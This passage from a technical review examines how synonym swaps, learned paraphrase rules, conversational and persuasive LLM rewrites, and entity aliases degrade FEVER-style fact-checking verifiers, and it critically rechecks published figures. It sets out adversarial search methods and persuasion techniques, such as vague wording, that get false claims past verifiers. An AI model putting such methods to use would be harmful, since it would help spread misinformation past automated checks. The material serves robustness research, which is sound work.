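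1. The program picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours in the adjusted vectors and drops any that are too far away.
3. A language model checks which of them fit the surrounding words, and the program keeps the best four.
4. The program tries each one in the sentence and keeps the one that most increases the probability of the wrong label it wants.

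The search starts with 60 copies of the original sentence, each with one such change. In every round, the program submits all 60 to the target model. If the most successful version gets the wrong label, the search ends. Otherwise, the program keeps that version and creates 59 new ones. For each new version, it picks two parents at random, favoring the better ones. It takes each word at random from one parent or the other, then changes one more word. A new version can therefore inherit damaging substitutes from both parents. The program stops after 20 rounds without success.

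Alzantot and colleagues tested the search on a natural language inference model, the kind of model that verifiers use for the verdict step. They changed only the sentence that corresponds to a claim, and at most a quarter of its words. The attack succeeded on 70 per cent of 500 sentence pairs that the model had labelled correctly. In one pair, the evidence was "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line." The model correctly labelled the claim "A runner wants to head for the finish line" as implied by the evidence. When the attack changed "runner" to "racer" in the claim, the model labelled it a contradiction.

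The model was easy to mislead because it added up the word vectors in each sentence and so ignored word order. Alzantot and colleagues did not have people check whether these rewrites kept their labels. Their volunteers labelled only the film reviews from a separate experiment, where 92.3 per cent of the answers matched the original label.

### Hand-checked substitutions in FEVER claims

In *DeSePtion*, Hidey and colleagues used this search on FEVER claims to attack a model trained on claims paired with the correct evidence. For example, they replaced "created" with "established" and "leader" with "chief". They then removed ungrammatical claims and claims whose label no longer fitted the evidence, which makes their results easier to interpret than those of the WordNet attack.

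The FEVER2.0 competition ran the resulting 174 claims through several verifiers. The table gives the average error, measured as 100 per cent minus the FEVER score. Hidey and colleagues call this potency, though it corresponds to what Thorne and colleagues call raw potency.

| Label | Claims | Potency (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SUPPORTED | 92 | 70 |
| REFUTED | 57 | 70 |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | 25 | 38 |

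Some verifiers may have defaulted to NOT ENOUGH INFO, so the lower figure for that label does not mean that they understood those claims better. The figure is also based on only 25 claims, so each one changes it by four percentage points.

There is no error rate for the same 174 claims before the substitutions. The verifiers that Hidey and colleagues list for the competition had error rates of about 31 to 43 per cent on the ordinary test set, so 70 per cent is probably a large increase. But the search looked for synonyms that would fool a model, so an ordinary speaker's choice of words would probably cause fewer errors.

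Hidey and colleagues also built a verifier to withstand their attacks and compared it with their earlier system on the development claims. On lexical substitutions, evidence recall rose from 65.71 to 75.71 per cent, but label accuracy fell from 33.33 to 29.76 per cent. The accuracy figures fit a set of 84 claims, so the drop would be only three claims and could easily be chance. Still, finding the evidence more often did not produce better verdicts. Both accuracies are very low, given that a program that always answered SUPPORTED would be right on just over half of the full set of 174 claims.

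One original claim was that the film *The Last Song* "began filming on Monday June 14th 2009", and the search replaced "filming" with "shooting". According to Wikipedia, filming lasted from June 15 to August 18, so the claim is REFUTED. In the verdict step, a verifier has to match "shooting" to "filming" and detect that the dates differ by a day. The date comparison was already necessary before the substitution, so some errors on such claims may have nothing to do with synonyms.

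### Adjective swaps and language-model verifiers

Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FACTEVAL*, tested simpler substitutions on newer models. Their program replaces the adjectives in a claim with WordNet synonyms, without searching for the most damaging ones. Other edits change the form of words but not their meaning, such as shortening "did not" to "didn't" or writing "number 23" as "number twenty-three". The test set had 9,999 FEVER claims, divided equally among the three labels. The models received evidence with each claim, which isolates the verdict step.

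Mamta and Cocarascu trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on FEVER. They also used three larger models without further training: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. These have seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. "Zero-shot" prompts contained only instructions, "few-shot" prompts also contained two examples of each label, and "step by step" prompts included an instruction to reason before answering. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

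| Model | Original claims | Synonyms | Contractions | Numbers as words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 94.01 | 81.35 | 81.36 | 81.58 |
| Llama, zero-shot | 57.43 | 46.82 | 47.55 | 47.21 |
| Llama, few-shot | 66.63 | 63.19 | 63.25 | 63.18 |
| Mistral, zero-shot | 72.73 | 69.72 | 70.32 | 70.22 |
| Mistral, few-shot | 83.82 | 81.22 | 81.87 | 81.80 |
| Mistral, step by step | 81.11 | 75.12 | 75.99 | 75.90 |
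| Gemma, zero-shot | 77.44 | 74.26 | 75.74 | 74.70 |
| Gemma, few-shot | 61.25 | 49.00 | 49.54 | 49.20 |
| Gemma, step by step | 72.07 | 65.42 | 66.39 | 66.27 |

By these figures, synonyms lowered BERT's accuracy by almost 13 points and Mistral's by only 3 to 6. But the three kinds of edit have suspiciously similar effects. Most FEVER claims contain nothing to contract. If the program left those claims unchanged, contractions could lower BERT's accuracy by 12.65 points only if more than one claim in eight contained a phrase to contract and BERT got nearly all of those claims wrong after the edit. If each rewritten set instead contains only the claims that the edit changed, it would be a coincidence for such different sets to give nearly the same accuracy. More likely, something else differed between the original and rewritten sets, such as text formatting.

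The difference between the synonym and contraction columns may therefore be a better guide to the effect of synonyms. It ranges from 0.01 points for BERT to 1.48 for zero-shot Gemma, far below the 13 points that the table first suggests. This difference would underestimate the effect if contractions also cause the models to make errors.

The few-shot results for Gemma are more clearly inconsistent. Mamta and Cocarascu report an attack success rate of 8.12 per cent for synonyms, but accuracy fell from 61.25 to 49.00 per cent, a proportional loss of 20 per cent. The reported rate would fit a starting accuracy of about 53.3 per cent, so Gemma may have lost about 4 points instead of 12. For BERT, the success rate of 13.46 per cent equals the proportional loss of accuracy. This is a net figure, so if some rewrites corrected earlier mistakes, more than 13.46 per cent of the claims BERT had labelled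 correctly must have become wrong.

Showing Mistral examples of edited claims did not improve its accuracy on claims with synonyms. When Mamta and Cocarascu put six original and six edited examples in its prompt, its accuracy on ordinary claims rose from 83.82 to 87.37 per cent, but its accuracy on claims with synonyms fell slightly, from 81.22 to 79.89 per cent.

These tests supplied the models with evidence, so they did not measure any effect on retrieval. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) includes a synonym attack on fact-checkers that search for evidence themselves. It replaces common words with rare or formal ones, which are less likely to match the wording of useful pages. Replacing "bought" with "procured", for instance, barely affects a human reader but could weaken a keyword search.

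### When the substitute changes the claim

All these methods can produce a word that is a dictionary synonym of the original but doesn't fit its meaning in the claim. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a film review that says "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" for this meaning of "recommend", and "urge" for another meaning, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. A program that ignores which meaning is intended can produce "I highly urge it".

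One study examined 26,600 substitutions from a WordNet attack on a news classifier. Only 20.2 per cent used a synonym for the word's meaning in context, while 75.4 per cent used a synonym for a different meaning. The attack searched for words that would fool the classifier, and a word with the wrong meaning is more likely to do that. Synonyms chosen at random would probably match the intended meaning more often, but would still be unreliable.

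Adjusted word vectors are no safer. Chiang and Lee looked at the 30 nearest neighbours of each word an attack had replaced. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms for the right meaning, and about one was a synonym for another meaning. They used WordNet to identify synonyms, so they may have rejected some acceptable substitutes. Also, Alzantot and colleagues considered only the nearest eight neighbours. A stricter distance limit would not solve the problem, because synonyms for the wrong meaning are often as close as those for the right one.

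Checking the part of speech also doesn't ensure that a synonym preserves the meaning. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* uses WordNet synonyms as a comparison attack and requires each substitute to be the same part of speech as the original. This stops a noun from replacing a verb, but it doesn't stop "urge" from replacing "recommend", since both are verbs. The program would first have to identify the word's meaning in context, as Chiang and Lee suggest.

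Replacing words in names causes a different error. One example in *FACTEVAL* changes "A good Day to Die Hard stars Bruce Willis as John McClane" to "A nice Day to Die Hard stars Bruce Willis as John McClane". "Nice" is the wrong synonym because "good" here means suitable, not pleasant. But even a perfect synonym would be wrong, because the word is part of a film's title and no film has the new title. NOT ENOUGH INFO is therefore a reasonable answer. The change could also keep a complete system from finding the evidence. Enhanced ESIM, for example, would discard the page on *A Good Day to Die Hard* because the claim no longer contains "good".

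The WordNet attack and back-translation damaged names in different ways. Back-translation sometimes replaced them with pronouns, but FEVER requires claims to name their subjects directly because a verifier cannot search for evidence about "he" or "it". A program could avoid both errors by detecting names first and leaving them unchanged.

Broader and narrower terms are harder to catch because the result often reads well. Replacing "cat" with the broader term "animal" makes the false claim "Lassie is a cat" true, while replacing "dog" with the narrower term "poodle" makes the true claim "Lassie is a dog" false. Hidey and colleagues deliberately allowed broader and narrower terms as well as true synonyms. Their manual check removed claims whose labels had become wrong, but some of the remaining 174 may still be one-way rewrites.

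## Rewrites produced by language models and learned rules

Thorne and Vlachos's templates cover only the rewordings they thought of. A program can search for harmful rewordings by paraphrasing many sentences and recording which changes make a model fail. Other programs use a language model to rewrite the whole claim, which produces more natural sentences but makes it harder to tell whether the meaning has stayed the same.

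### Learning rules from a model's mistakes

Ribeiro and colleagues call their version of the first approach Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules. They designed it for models that answer questions or judge whether a film review is positive, and it needs nothing from the model except its answers. It has four steps:

1. The program paraphrases each sentence by translating it into Portuguese and French and back into English. It drops paraphrases with a low score on the translation-based measure that Thorne and colleagues later borrowed for their WordNet attack.
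2. It submits the paraphrases to the model and keeps those that turn a right answer into a wrong one.
3. It turns each change into a replacement rule. If the model fails when "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?", the shortest rule replaces "What" with "Which". The program also proposes narrower rules, such as one that makes this change only before a noun.
4. It discards rules that often change the meaning and selects a small set from the rest.

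The last step keeps a rule only if it produces equivalent sentences at least 90 per cent of the time, according to the translation score. The shortest rule in this example fails because it would turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?"

Simply taking the rules that cause the most errors would give a repetitive set, since several rules may affect the same sentences. Let $S(x, r(x))$ be the translation score when rule $r$ rewrites sentence $x$, and let $F(x, r(x))$ be 1 if the rewrite is an acceptable paraphrase that makes the model fail and 0 otherwise. The program looks for a small set of rules $R$ that makes this total as large as possible:

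$$\sum_{x}\ \max_{r \in R}\ S(x, r(x))\,F(x, r(x))$$

Each sentence counts once, through the rule that does best on it. Suppose one rule makes the model fail on sentences 1 to 5, another on sentences 1 to 4, and a third on sentences 6 and 7, all with equal scores. The best pair is the first and the third, although the second rule causes twice as many failures as the third. Comparing every possible set would take too long, so the program adds one rule at a time, choosing the one that raises the total most. This method always reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible total.

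People then check the selected rules and reject many of them. Experts recruited by Ribeiro and colleagues accepted an average of 17.3 out of 20 rules for film reviews, but only 8.7 out of 20 for questions about images.

The accepted rules can also help repair a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied them to the training data and retrained each model on the enlarged set. Before retraining, the rules turned 12.6 per cent of each model's correct answers into wrong ones. Afterwards, the figure was 1.4 per cent for the image-question model and 3.4 per cent for the review model, and accuracy on ordinary data hardly changed. But the test used the same rules as the training, so it does not show that the models had become robust to other rewordings.

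### Learned rules on FEVER claims

Thorne and colleagues tried three sets of learned rules on FEVER. One came from the film-review model. The program learned the other two from NSMN's predictions, one using 1,000 development claims and the other using all 9,999. The smaller run took about a day and the larger one more than two months, because the number of queries grows with the square of the number of claims.

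The table gives each system's FEVER score on the rewritten claims, in per cent.

| System | Rules from 9,999 claims | Rules from 1,000 claims | Rules from film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 58.26 | 62.66 | 68.67 |
| NSMN | 47.85 | 53.35 | 64.56 |
| HexaF | 50.15 | 55.06 | 62.86 |
| Enhanced ESIM | 46.75 | 48.05 | 62.26 |
| TF-IDF + ESIM | 28.13 | 31.03 | 31.03 |
| TF-IDF + Decomposable Attention | 21.82 | 26.43 | 26.43 |
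| Average | 42.16 | 46.10 | 52.64 |

The six systems averaged 55.21 per cent on unmodified claims, so the rules from the longest run lowered the average by 13 points and the film-review rules by less than 3. (Both baselines have identical scores in the last two columns, which would be a strange coincidence for two different sets of claims and may be a copying error.)

The rules also worked against systems that were not used to produce them. With the rules from the longest run, NSMN scored about 16 points below its competition result, Enhanced ESIM about 15 and HexaF about 12. All three classify claims with similar networks, which may be why they share weaknesses. The Transformer system, however, scored slightly above its competition result.

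Thorne and colleagues judged more than a third of the claims from even the best set to be faulty, which is enough to account for the whole 13-point drop. Some rules worked well, such as replacing "movie" with "film". Others changed the meaning. Replacing "a" with "the" turns "Frank Sinatra is a musician" into "Frank Sinatra is the musician". Some rules deleted the word "only". "Frank Sinatra was only a singer" is false because he also acted, but the claim is true without "only", so the old label is wrong.

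Rules from film reviews produced more of these errors. A change that is harmless in a review can ruin a factual claim. For example, Ribeiro's experts accepted a rule that shortens "The movie is terrible" to "It is terrible". In a FEVER claim, the same rule would remove the subject that the verifier has to look up.

Learned rules also tend to make small edits. The paraphrases Ribeiro's program found for questions about images changed about 6 characters on average, while those written by people trying to fool the same model changed about 18. A program has to be able to rewrite the whole sentence to imitate the way people reword a claim.

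### FEVER claims in conversational style

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?*, used a language model to turn FEVER's claims into conversational remarks. They fine-tuned BART, a model that generates text from other text, on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, a collection of dialogues in which one speaker draws on Wikipedia sentences. BART learned to produce that speaker's reply from the Wikipedia sentence alone. They then gave it FEVER claims instead of Wikipedia sentences. For instance, it turned "Kung Fu Panda was released in theaters in 2006" into "Have you watched Kung Fu Panda? It came out in 2006."

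Many of the outputs were unusable, so Kim and colleagues generated more than 460 candidates for each claim and passed them through four filters:

- **Copying.** The first filter removed candidates that repeated the original almost word for word. About 96 per cent survived.
- **Names.** The second removed candidates that had lost the names in the claim, often because BART had replaced them with pronouns. This left 46 per cent.
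- **Entailment.** A natural language inference model checked whether the original implied the candidate, and whether the candidate contradicted the original. Only 6.3 per cent of the candidates, about 29 per claim, passed this filter as well.
- **Style.** Simple classifiers tried to tell the remaining candidates from real dialogue. The program repeatedly discarded those that they recognised most easily, until at most three were left.

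The entailment filter is weaker than the definition of a meaning-preserving rewrite. The original must imply the candidate, but the candidate only has to avoid contradicting the original, so a rewrite can pass without implying the original. One FEVER claim is that 44 per cent of American adults had consumed alcohol in the last month. Its conversational version drops "among Americans", so evidence about American drinking no longer settles it. Another claim, that Arjit Singh "goes unmentioned" in the Indian media, becomes the weaker claim that he "doesn't get much attention".

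To check the labels, Kim and colleagues asked people to judge 100 sampled claims against the evidence, with three people judging each claim. Their answers matched the official label for 82 per cent of the conversational rewrites, compared with 96 per cent of the original FEVER claims and 50 per cent of the rewrites that the filters had removed. The filters therefore helped a great deal, but doubtful labels were still much more common among the remaining rewrites than among the originals.

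The test set should be cleaner, because for all 5,615 of its SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims, three annotators chose the version that best fitted the label and evidence, or wrote a new one in the few cases where none was suitable. Nobody did this for the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, which make up about a third of the set.

### How verifiers handled the conversational claims

The researchers tested two methods of page retrieval. For WikiAPI, the word-matching search that Enhanced ESIM uses, page recall (the share of correct pages found) fell from 90.0 per cent on the original claims to 72.2 per cent on the conversational ones. Dense Passage Retrieval compares claims and passages as lists of numbers, so it can match texts that share few words. Its page recall fell less, from 84.0 to 79.6 per cent.

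The verdict step used a network that compares several evidence sentences with the claim and with each other. One version encoded the text with BERT, and the other with CorefBERT, a variant trained to recognise when two expressions refer to the same thing. The table gives results in per cent. The "oracle" evidence consisted of five sentences, including the correct ones.

| Evidence | Verdict model | Accuracy, original claims | Accuracy, conversational claims | FEVER score, original claims | FEVER score, conversational claims |
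| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | BERT | 69.7 | 57.3 | – | – |
| Oracle | CorefBERT | 77.5 | 67.7 | – | – |
| WikiAPI | BERT | 67.5 | 53.2 | 62.4 | 43.6 |
| WikiAPI | CorefBERT | 73.8 | 60.9 | 69.5 | 52.4 |
| Dense retrieval | BERT | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.4 | 41.5 |
| Dense retrieval | CorefBERT | 61.1 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 55.4 |

Kim and colleagues write that accuracy and FEVER score fell significantly for every system, but in the last row accuracy is almost unchanged and the FEVER score rises by 3 points. The unusual figures in that row are those for the original claims, where CorefBERT does worse than BERT, although it does much better with the other two sources of evidence. Something may have gone wrong in that run, so it is weak evidence that dense retrieval solves the problem.

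Elsewhere the losses are large, and unfamiliar style cannot explain them, because the researchers trained a separate copy of each system on conversational claims before testing it on such claims. The systems in most other experiments had seen only the original claims. However, only the test claims were checked manually, so wrong labels in the training claims may have produced worse verifiers.

Changed meanings could also explain some of the loss in the verdict step. With the correct evidence, accuracy fell by 12.4 points for BERT and 9.8 for CorefBERT. People's results on original and conversational claims differed by 14 points. If the test set had as many doubtful labels as the sample that people judged, those labels could account for the whole loss. The manual check makes this unlikely, but the effect of style alone is probably smaller than the table suggests.

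Kim and colleagues traced retrieval errors on conversational claims to filler words, which WikiAPI and a TF-IDF retriever treated as the subject of the claim. They listed the ten pages that each method returned most often for these claims. WikiAPI's list included the pages titled "It", "I", "You", "He" and "They", as well as a band and an album called *Yes*. The TF-IDF list included pages such as "Yeah Yeah" and an Australian football club called Yea. The list for dense retrieval contained no such pages.

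This comparison shows that filler words lead retrievers to the wrong pages, but not how much they reduce recall. Measuring that would have required adding "yeah" or "you know" to claims and changing nothing else. Vague references also cause retrieval errors. Given the conversational claim that an actor "was with Fox at one point", a retriever that only matches words returns the page about the animal, not the broadcasting company.

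### Rewriting informal claims before checking them

If informal wording hides the subject of a claim, a verifier could rewrite the claim in standard form before checking it. *BiCon-Gate* (Park and Zubiaga, 2026, ninth FEVER workshop) tested this on DialFact, a set of claims made as replies in longer conversations. About 42 per cent of these claims contain a pronoun, and the name it refers to may be several turns back.

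Their program first repairs contractions, punctuation and capital letters. It then replaces pronouns with the names they stand for, so that "He recorded it in 1956" might become "Elvis recorded Heartbreak Hotel in 1956". The last component is a gate that decides whether to use the rewritten claim or go back to the original. It gives each rewrite the score

$$s = 0.4\,e + 0.2\,m + 0.4\,(1-c)$$

Here the gate compares the rewrite with the original claim and its conversation. A natural language inference model estimates the probability that each text implies the other, and $e$ is the smaller of the two. It also estimates the probability that each contradicts the other, and $c$ is the larger of the two. The similarity between the original and rewritten claims is $m$. For verdicts, the gate accepts a rewrite if $s$ is at least 0.7.

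This makes the gate stricter than Kim and colleagues' filter about rewrites where the implication holds in only one direction. If it fails completely in the other direction, $e$ is 0 and the score cannot exceed 0.6, so the gate rejects the rewrite. Park and Zubiaga lowered the threshold to 0.5 for retrieval, which such a rewrite can reach. A slight change of meaning does less harm in retrieval because the verifier can still find the right page.

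The table gives their main results in per cent. Recall is for the first search, which returns 180 passages for each claim. The whole system used only the best passage as evidence.

| Version of the claim | Recall | Accuracy with correct evidence | Accuracy of the whole system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 73.89 | 62.67 | 34.85 |
| Contractions, punctuation and capitals repaired | 73.22 | 62.80 | 35.02 |
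| Pronouns replaced as well | 76.54 | 63.15 | 34.10 |
| Pronouns replaced, with gate | 76.53 | 63.77 | 35.54 |
| Full rewrite by a language model | – | 58.27 | – |

Repairing the surface of the text made almost no difference. Replacing pronouns improved the search by almost 3 points but made the whole system slightly worse, mainly because it did much worse on REFUTED claims. The gate recovered this loss and left the system 0.69 points better than with the original claims, but the method needed several additional models and slowed the system. The gain may be small partly because the search always included the earlier conversation, so the missing names were often in the query already.

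Chamoun, Saeidi and Vlachos (2023), an earlier study that Park and Zubiaga cite, found the same conflict. Replacing pronouns raised page recall from 56.85 to 67.00 per cent but lowered verdict accuracy from 44.06 to 42.71 per cent. If the program replaces a pronoun with the wrong name, the verifier checks a different claim.

The last row of the table shows the risk of simply asking a language model to tidy up the claim. Park and Zubiaga gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model all the editing tasks at once and told it not to change the meaning. Its rewrites lowered accuracy by 4.4 points even though the verifier had the correct evidence. The gate accepted fewer than 1% of them.

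Park and Zubiaga's program doesn't directly fix the failure Kim and colleagues found, because it leaves filler words in place. Removing "yeah" and "you know" before the search would be a more direct remedy and less likely to change the claim.

### Plain rewording by recent language models

Current language models can paraphrase a claim on request, without special training or the need to generate and reject hundreds of candidates. They can also make it more persuasive, vaguer or longer. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* separates the effects of paraphrasing and persuasion better than most studies because it tests neutral and persuasive rewrites on the same verifiers. A small Qwen2.5 model wrote both kinds. The researchers trained three verifiers on the original claims, left out the NOT ENOUGH INFO label, and supplied the correct evidence. The table shows percentage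 accuracy on FEVER.

| Claims | RoBERTa | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 94.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Translated into German and back | 92.2 | 87.9 | 89.1 |
| Neutral paraphrase | 91.2 | 86.7 | 87.6 |
| Informal style | 90.1 | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| Persuasive wording | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.0 |

The three kinds of plain rewording lower scores by 2 to 4 points. On FEVEROUS, a related dataset with longer claims and more evidence for each, the drop is less than 2 points. No one checked these rewrites by hand, so even these small drops may be partly due to changes in meaning.

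Informal style hurt the verifiers' performance far less here than in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, even though these verifiers were not trained on informal claims. The newer language model was instructed to keep every fact and add none, whereas BART had been trained for conversation and often added remarks. The verifiers here also chose between only two labels. These differences make the comparison loose, but it suggests that the content BART added or lost mattered at least as much as the informal tone.

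In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with scientific claims. They tested 11 openly available models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, that check a claim against an image of a table or figure. Each claim appears twice in their dataset, once with the real image and once with an altered image that refutes it, so a model cannot do well by guessing from the claim's wording.

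A language model rewrote the claims as a researcher might ask it to. Correcting the grammar, improving the flow or matching the style of a conference did not lower any verifier's F1 score, a measure of how well it separates supported from refuted claims, by more than 2 points. Requests for a more cautious tone made all 11 verifiers more inclined to accept refuted claims, raising the estimated probability of "supported" by 2 to 9 points. Most verifiers were so confident to begin with that this seldom changed the verdict.

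Part of that shift is reasonable, because a cautious rewrite may change "46.6%" to "approximately 46.6%", which is a weaker claim and harder to refute. The shift remained after Wu and colleagues removed rewrites that hedged a number or a comparison, but other hedges can also weaken a claim. Four researchers checked 282 rewrites, mostly of the kinds most likely to alter the meaning, and judged 81.8% consistent with the original.

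### Added persuasion and added content

Rewriting claims with persuasive techniques such as appeals to popularity, slogans and deliberate vagueness lowered verifiers' accuracy on FEVER by 14 to 18 points, several times as much as neutral paraphrasing did. The accuracy of a copy of Llama not trained on FEVER fell from 89.3 to 77.1 per cent, about as much as the trained copy's, so training on FEVER did not cause the drop. The persuasive wording also reduced the share of correct pages among the first five results on FEVER, by 17 points for keyword search and 8 points for dense retrieval.

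These rewrites had to keep the claim's label, but not its meaning. An annotator checked 690 rewrites made with 23 techniques, and the researchers discarded the eight techniques that failed to keep the label often enough. About 90 per cent of the checked rewrites from the other 15 techniques kept the label. Most of the rest could no longer be verified from the evidence, and the verifiers could not get those claims right because they could answer only "true" or "false". Faulty rewrites could therefore account for up to about 10 points of the loss.

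Vague wording was the most effective technique for getting false claims accepted. In one example, "50 days" became "approximately one and a half months", which is closer to a one-way rewrite than to a paraphrase because the second phrase also fits other lengths of time. After this kind of rewording, the RoBERTa verifier accepted 38 per cent of the false claims it had previously rejected, compared with 7 per cent across all 15 techniques. Most of the other errors were true claims that the verifier now labelled false, which would be of little use to someone trying to spread a false story.

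In the study's most dramatic result, accuracy on FEVER fell to between 13 and 16 per cent when an attacker could query the verifier and pick the most harmful of the 15 versions of each claim. But picking this way also favours faulty rewrites. If each version independently has a 10 per cent chance of changing the claim's correct label, about 79 per cent of claims would have at least one faulty version among their 15. The result shows what a persistent attacker might achieve, but it greatly overstates how sensitive the verifiers are to wording alone.

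*DECEIVE-AFC* rewrote 1,642 real-world claims and tested three systems that use language models to search the web and judge what they find. Accuracy fell from 78.7 to 53.7 per cent for DEFAME, from 77.5 to 61.9 for HiSS, and from 66.1 to 51.1 for LEMMA. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, because there were only two labels and about equal numbers of each.

Many of these rewrites change more than the wording. Some add true but irrelevant statements, some replace a name with an indirect description that the system has to resolve, and others make the claim conditional or speculative. The researchers required close agreement in meaning while they searched for harmful versions. For the final count, they required only that a rewrite be fairly similar to the original and not contradict it, and people checked the cases that had failed the stricter test.

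The study does not compare these rewrites with neutral paraphrases. Its comparison attacks all distort spelling or characters, and they lowered DEFAME's accuracy by 6 to 8 points. It is therefore unknown how much of the 25-point loss a plain rewording would have caused.

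## Other names for entities, other forms for dates and numbers

A rewrite can change only how a claim refers to a person, a date or a quantity. These small edits affect the words a verifier depends on most, because the name usually determines which page the verifier opens, and a date or number is often the only thing that makes a claim false.

### Why an alias hides the right page

*DeSePtion* discusses how two verifiers handled the claim "Honeymoon is a major-label record by Elizabeth Woolridge Grant". Grant is the singer Lana Del Rey, and *Honeymoon* is one of her albums. To check the claim, a verifier needs her page and the album's page, titled "Honeymoon (Lana Del Rey album)".

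Enhanced ESIM could have trouble with both. It considers only the seven best search results for each noun phrase and discards any page whose title contains a word missing from the claim. It ignores anything in brackets in the title, as Hanselowski and colleagues explain. It would discard the singer's page even if the search engine found it, because the claim doesn't contain "Lana", "Del" or "Rey". The album's page would pass, since only "Honeymoon" is left of its title, but the search engine may never return it. Hanselowski and colleagues report this failure for the claim "Alex Jones is apolitical", where the search results did not include the right page, "Alex Jones (radio host)".

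NSMN also starts by matching keywords. About a tenth of Wikipedia's pages have a qualifier in brackets, and Nie and colleagues rank these by comparing the claim with the page's title and first sentence. Pages without a qualifier get the highest priority, so "Honeymoon", the page on wedding trips, would rank above the album's page. The same page misled the older of the two verifiers in *DeSePtion*. The newer one, which adds pages from a TF-IDF search and ranks all the titles with a neural network, found both correct pages.

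Aliases are most damaging to systems that search by title. TF-IDF helps because it also searches the text of pages, and Wikipedia's pages on performers often open with both their birth name and their stage name. For example, the page on the producer Murda Beatz begins with his birth name, Shane Lee Lindstrom. A rare surname in the claim can therefore lead a text search to the right page, even though the title is completely different.

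### The extra fact that an alias requires

Replacing a person's name with an alias doesn't change whether a claim is true, unless the claim is about the name itself. For example, "Lana Del Rey is a stage name" is true, but "Elizabeth Woolridge Grant is a stage name" is false.

But the old evidence may no longer be enough. A sentence describing *Honeymoon* as Lana Del Rey's album supports a claim that names Lana Del Rey, but the claim about Grant also needs a sentence, usually from a different page, establishing that Grant is Lana Del Rey. If a tester reuses the old evidence list, the FEVER score gives full credit to a system that returns only the sentence about the album, although that sentence does not settle the new claim. And if the tester gives the verdict step only that sentence as oracle evidence, NOT ENOUGH INFO is a reasonable answer.

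The alias also turns an easy kind of claim into a harder one. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), only 12.15 per cent of FEVER claims need evidence from more than one page. An earlier verifier by two of the *DeSePtion* researchers found all the evidence for 86 per cent of claims that needed one sentence, but for only 17 per cent of those that needed two. These figures suggest that an alias could lower recall substantially, but they don't predict by how much, because the two kinds of claim differ in more than their names.

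### Tests of aliases

Few studies directly test aliases in claim verification. The *Honeymoon* claim is a single example, and Hidey and colleagues give no separate score for claims of this type. The closest large test uses questions instead of claims and supplies no evidence, so it measures the knowledge stored in a language model.

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same question using the title of an entity's Wikipedia page and using another name for the entity. They took the other names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the page on *The New York Times*. For instance, the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

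In a pilot with 14,489 pairs of questions, changing the name turned a right answer from Pythia into a wrong one, or less often the reverse, in 23.7 per cent of pairs. The counts imply that Pythia was right in 49 per cent of pairs under the page's title and in 34 per cent under the other name. It lost about two fifths of the answers it had got right under the title.

Redirects include both misspellings and true aliases, but the main experiment separated them. All 13 models did best on small spelling changes, such as a missing accent. They were much less consistent on alternative names and abbreviations, especially initials such as "NYT". Long versions of a name caused less trouble, perhaps because they often contain part of the familiar one.

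Nishida and colleagues also asked Pythia directly whether two names referred to the same thing. It accepted only 33 per cent of the true pairs and rejected 71 per cent of the false ones, an average accuracy of 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. A verifier built on such a model could not reliably supply the missing link from memory. But Pythia dates from 2023 and was not trained to follow instructions, so a current model would probably do better. A verifier that retrieves the singer's page also has the link in its input.

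Dense retrieval, which searches by meaning instead of by shared words, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) explains that dense retrieval places "OKC" near "Oklahoma City", though the names share hardly any text, but its tests also show that dense retrieval misses some short names that a conventional text search finds. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues compared pairs of documents that differed only in a name. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", one document called the architect "Seyhun" and the other "Houshang Seyhoun". Across 250 questions, the retrievers tended to score the exact match higher. A retriever may still find a page with a lower score, but other pages can outrank it more easily.

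Another remedy is an alias table, which lists the known names for each entity but works only for the names it contains. *Learning Dense Representations for Entity Retrieval* (2019) gives the example of "European EADS", a name for Airbus that its table could not match. In *Replace, Don't Expand* (2025), a question-answering system retrieved a relevant page called "Apple Computer" but could not link it to "Apple Inc." because its alias table was incomplete.

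A proper test on FEVER would not be hard to build. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) describes a program that replaces a name in a passage with one of its aliases from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Researchers could do the same to FEVER's claims, as long as they also added to the evidence the sentence that links the two names.

### Two people with the same name

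Hidey and colleagues measured the opposite problem, in which several people or things share one name. They looked for FEVER claims containing a name that leads to a Wikipedia disambiguation page, which lists pages that share a title. They then wrote a new claim about another entry on the list. For example, "Kate Hudson is a left wing political activist" is about the general secretary of a British campaign against nuclear weapons, not the American actress.

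This is a new claim about a different person, so it is not a meaning-preserving rewrite. The verifier has to pick the right Kate Hudson, whereas with an alias it has to recognise that two names belong to one person, so the result can't replace a test of aliases.

The set contained 46 such claims, all SUPPORTED. The competition's verifiers had an average error of 50 per cent on them, compared with 70 per cent on SUPPORTED claims with substituted words. On the development claims, Hidey and colleagues' newer verifier found the evidence for 79.17 per cent, and their older one for 62.5 per cent. These percentages fit a set of only 24 claims, so the difference would be four claims.

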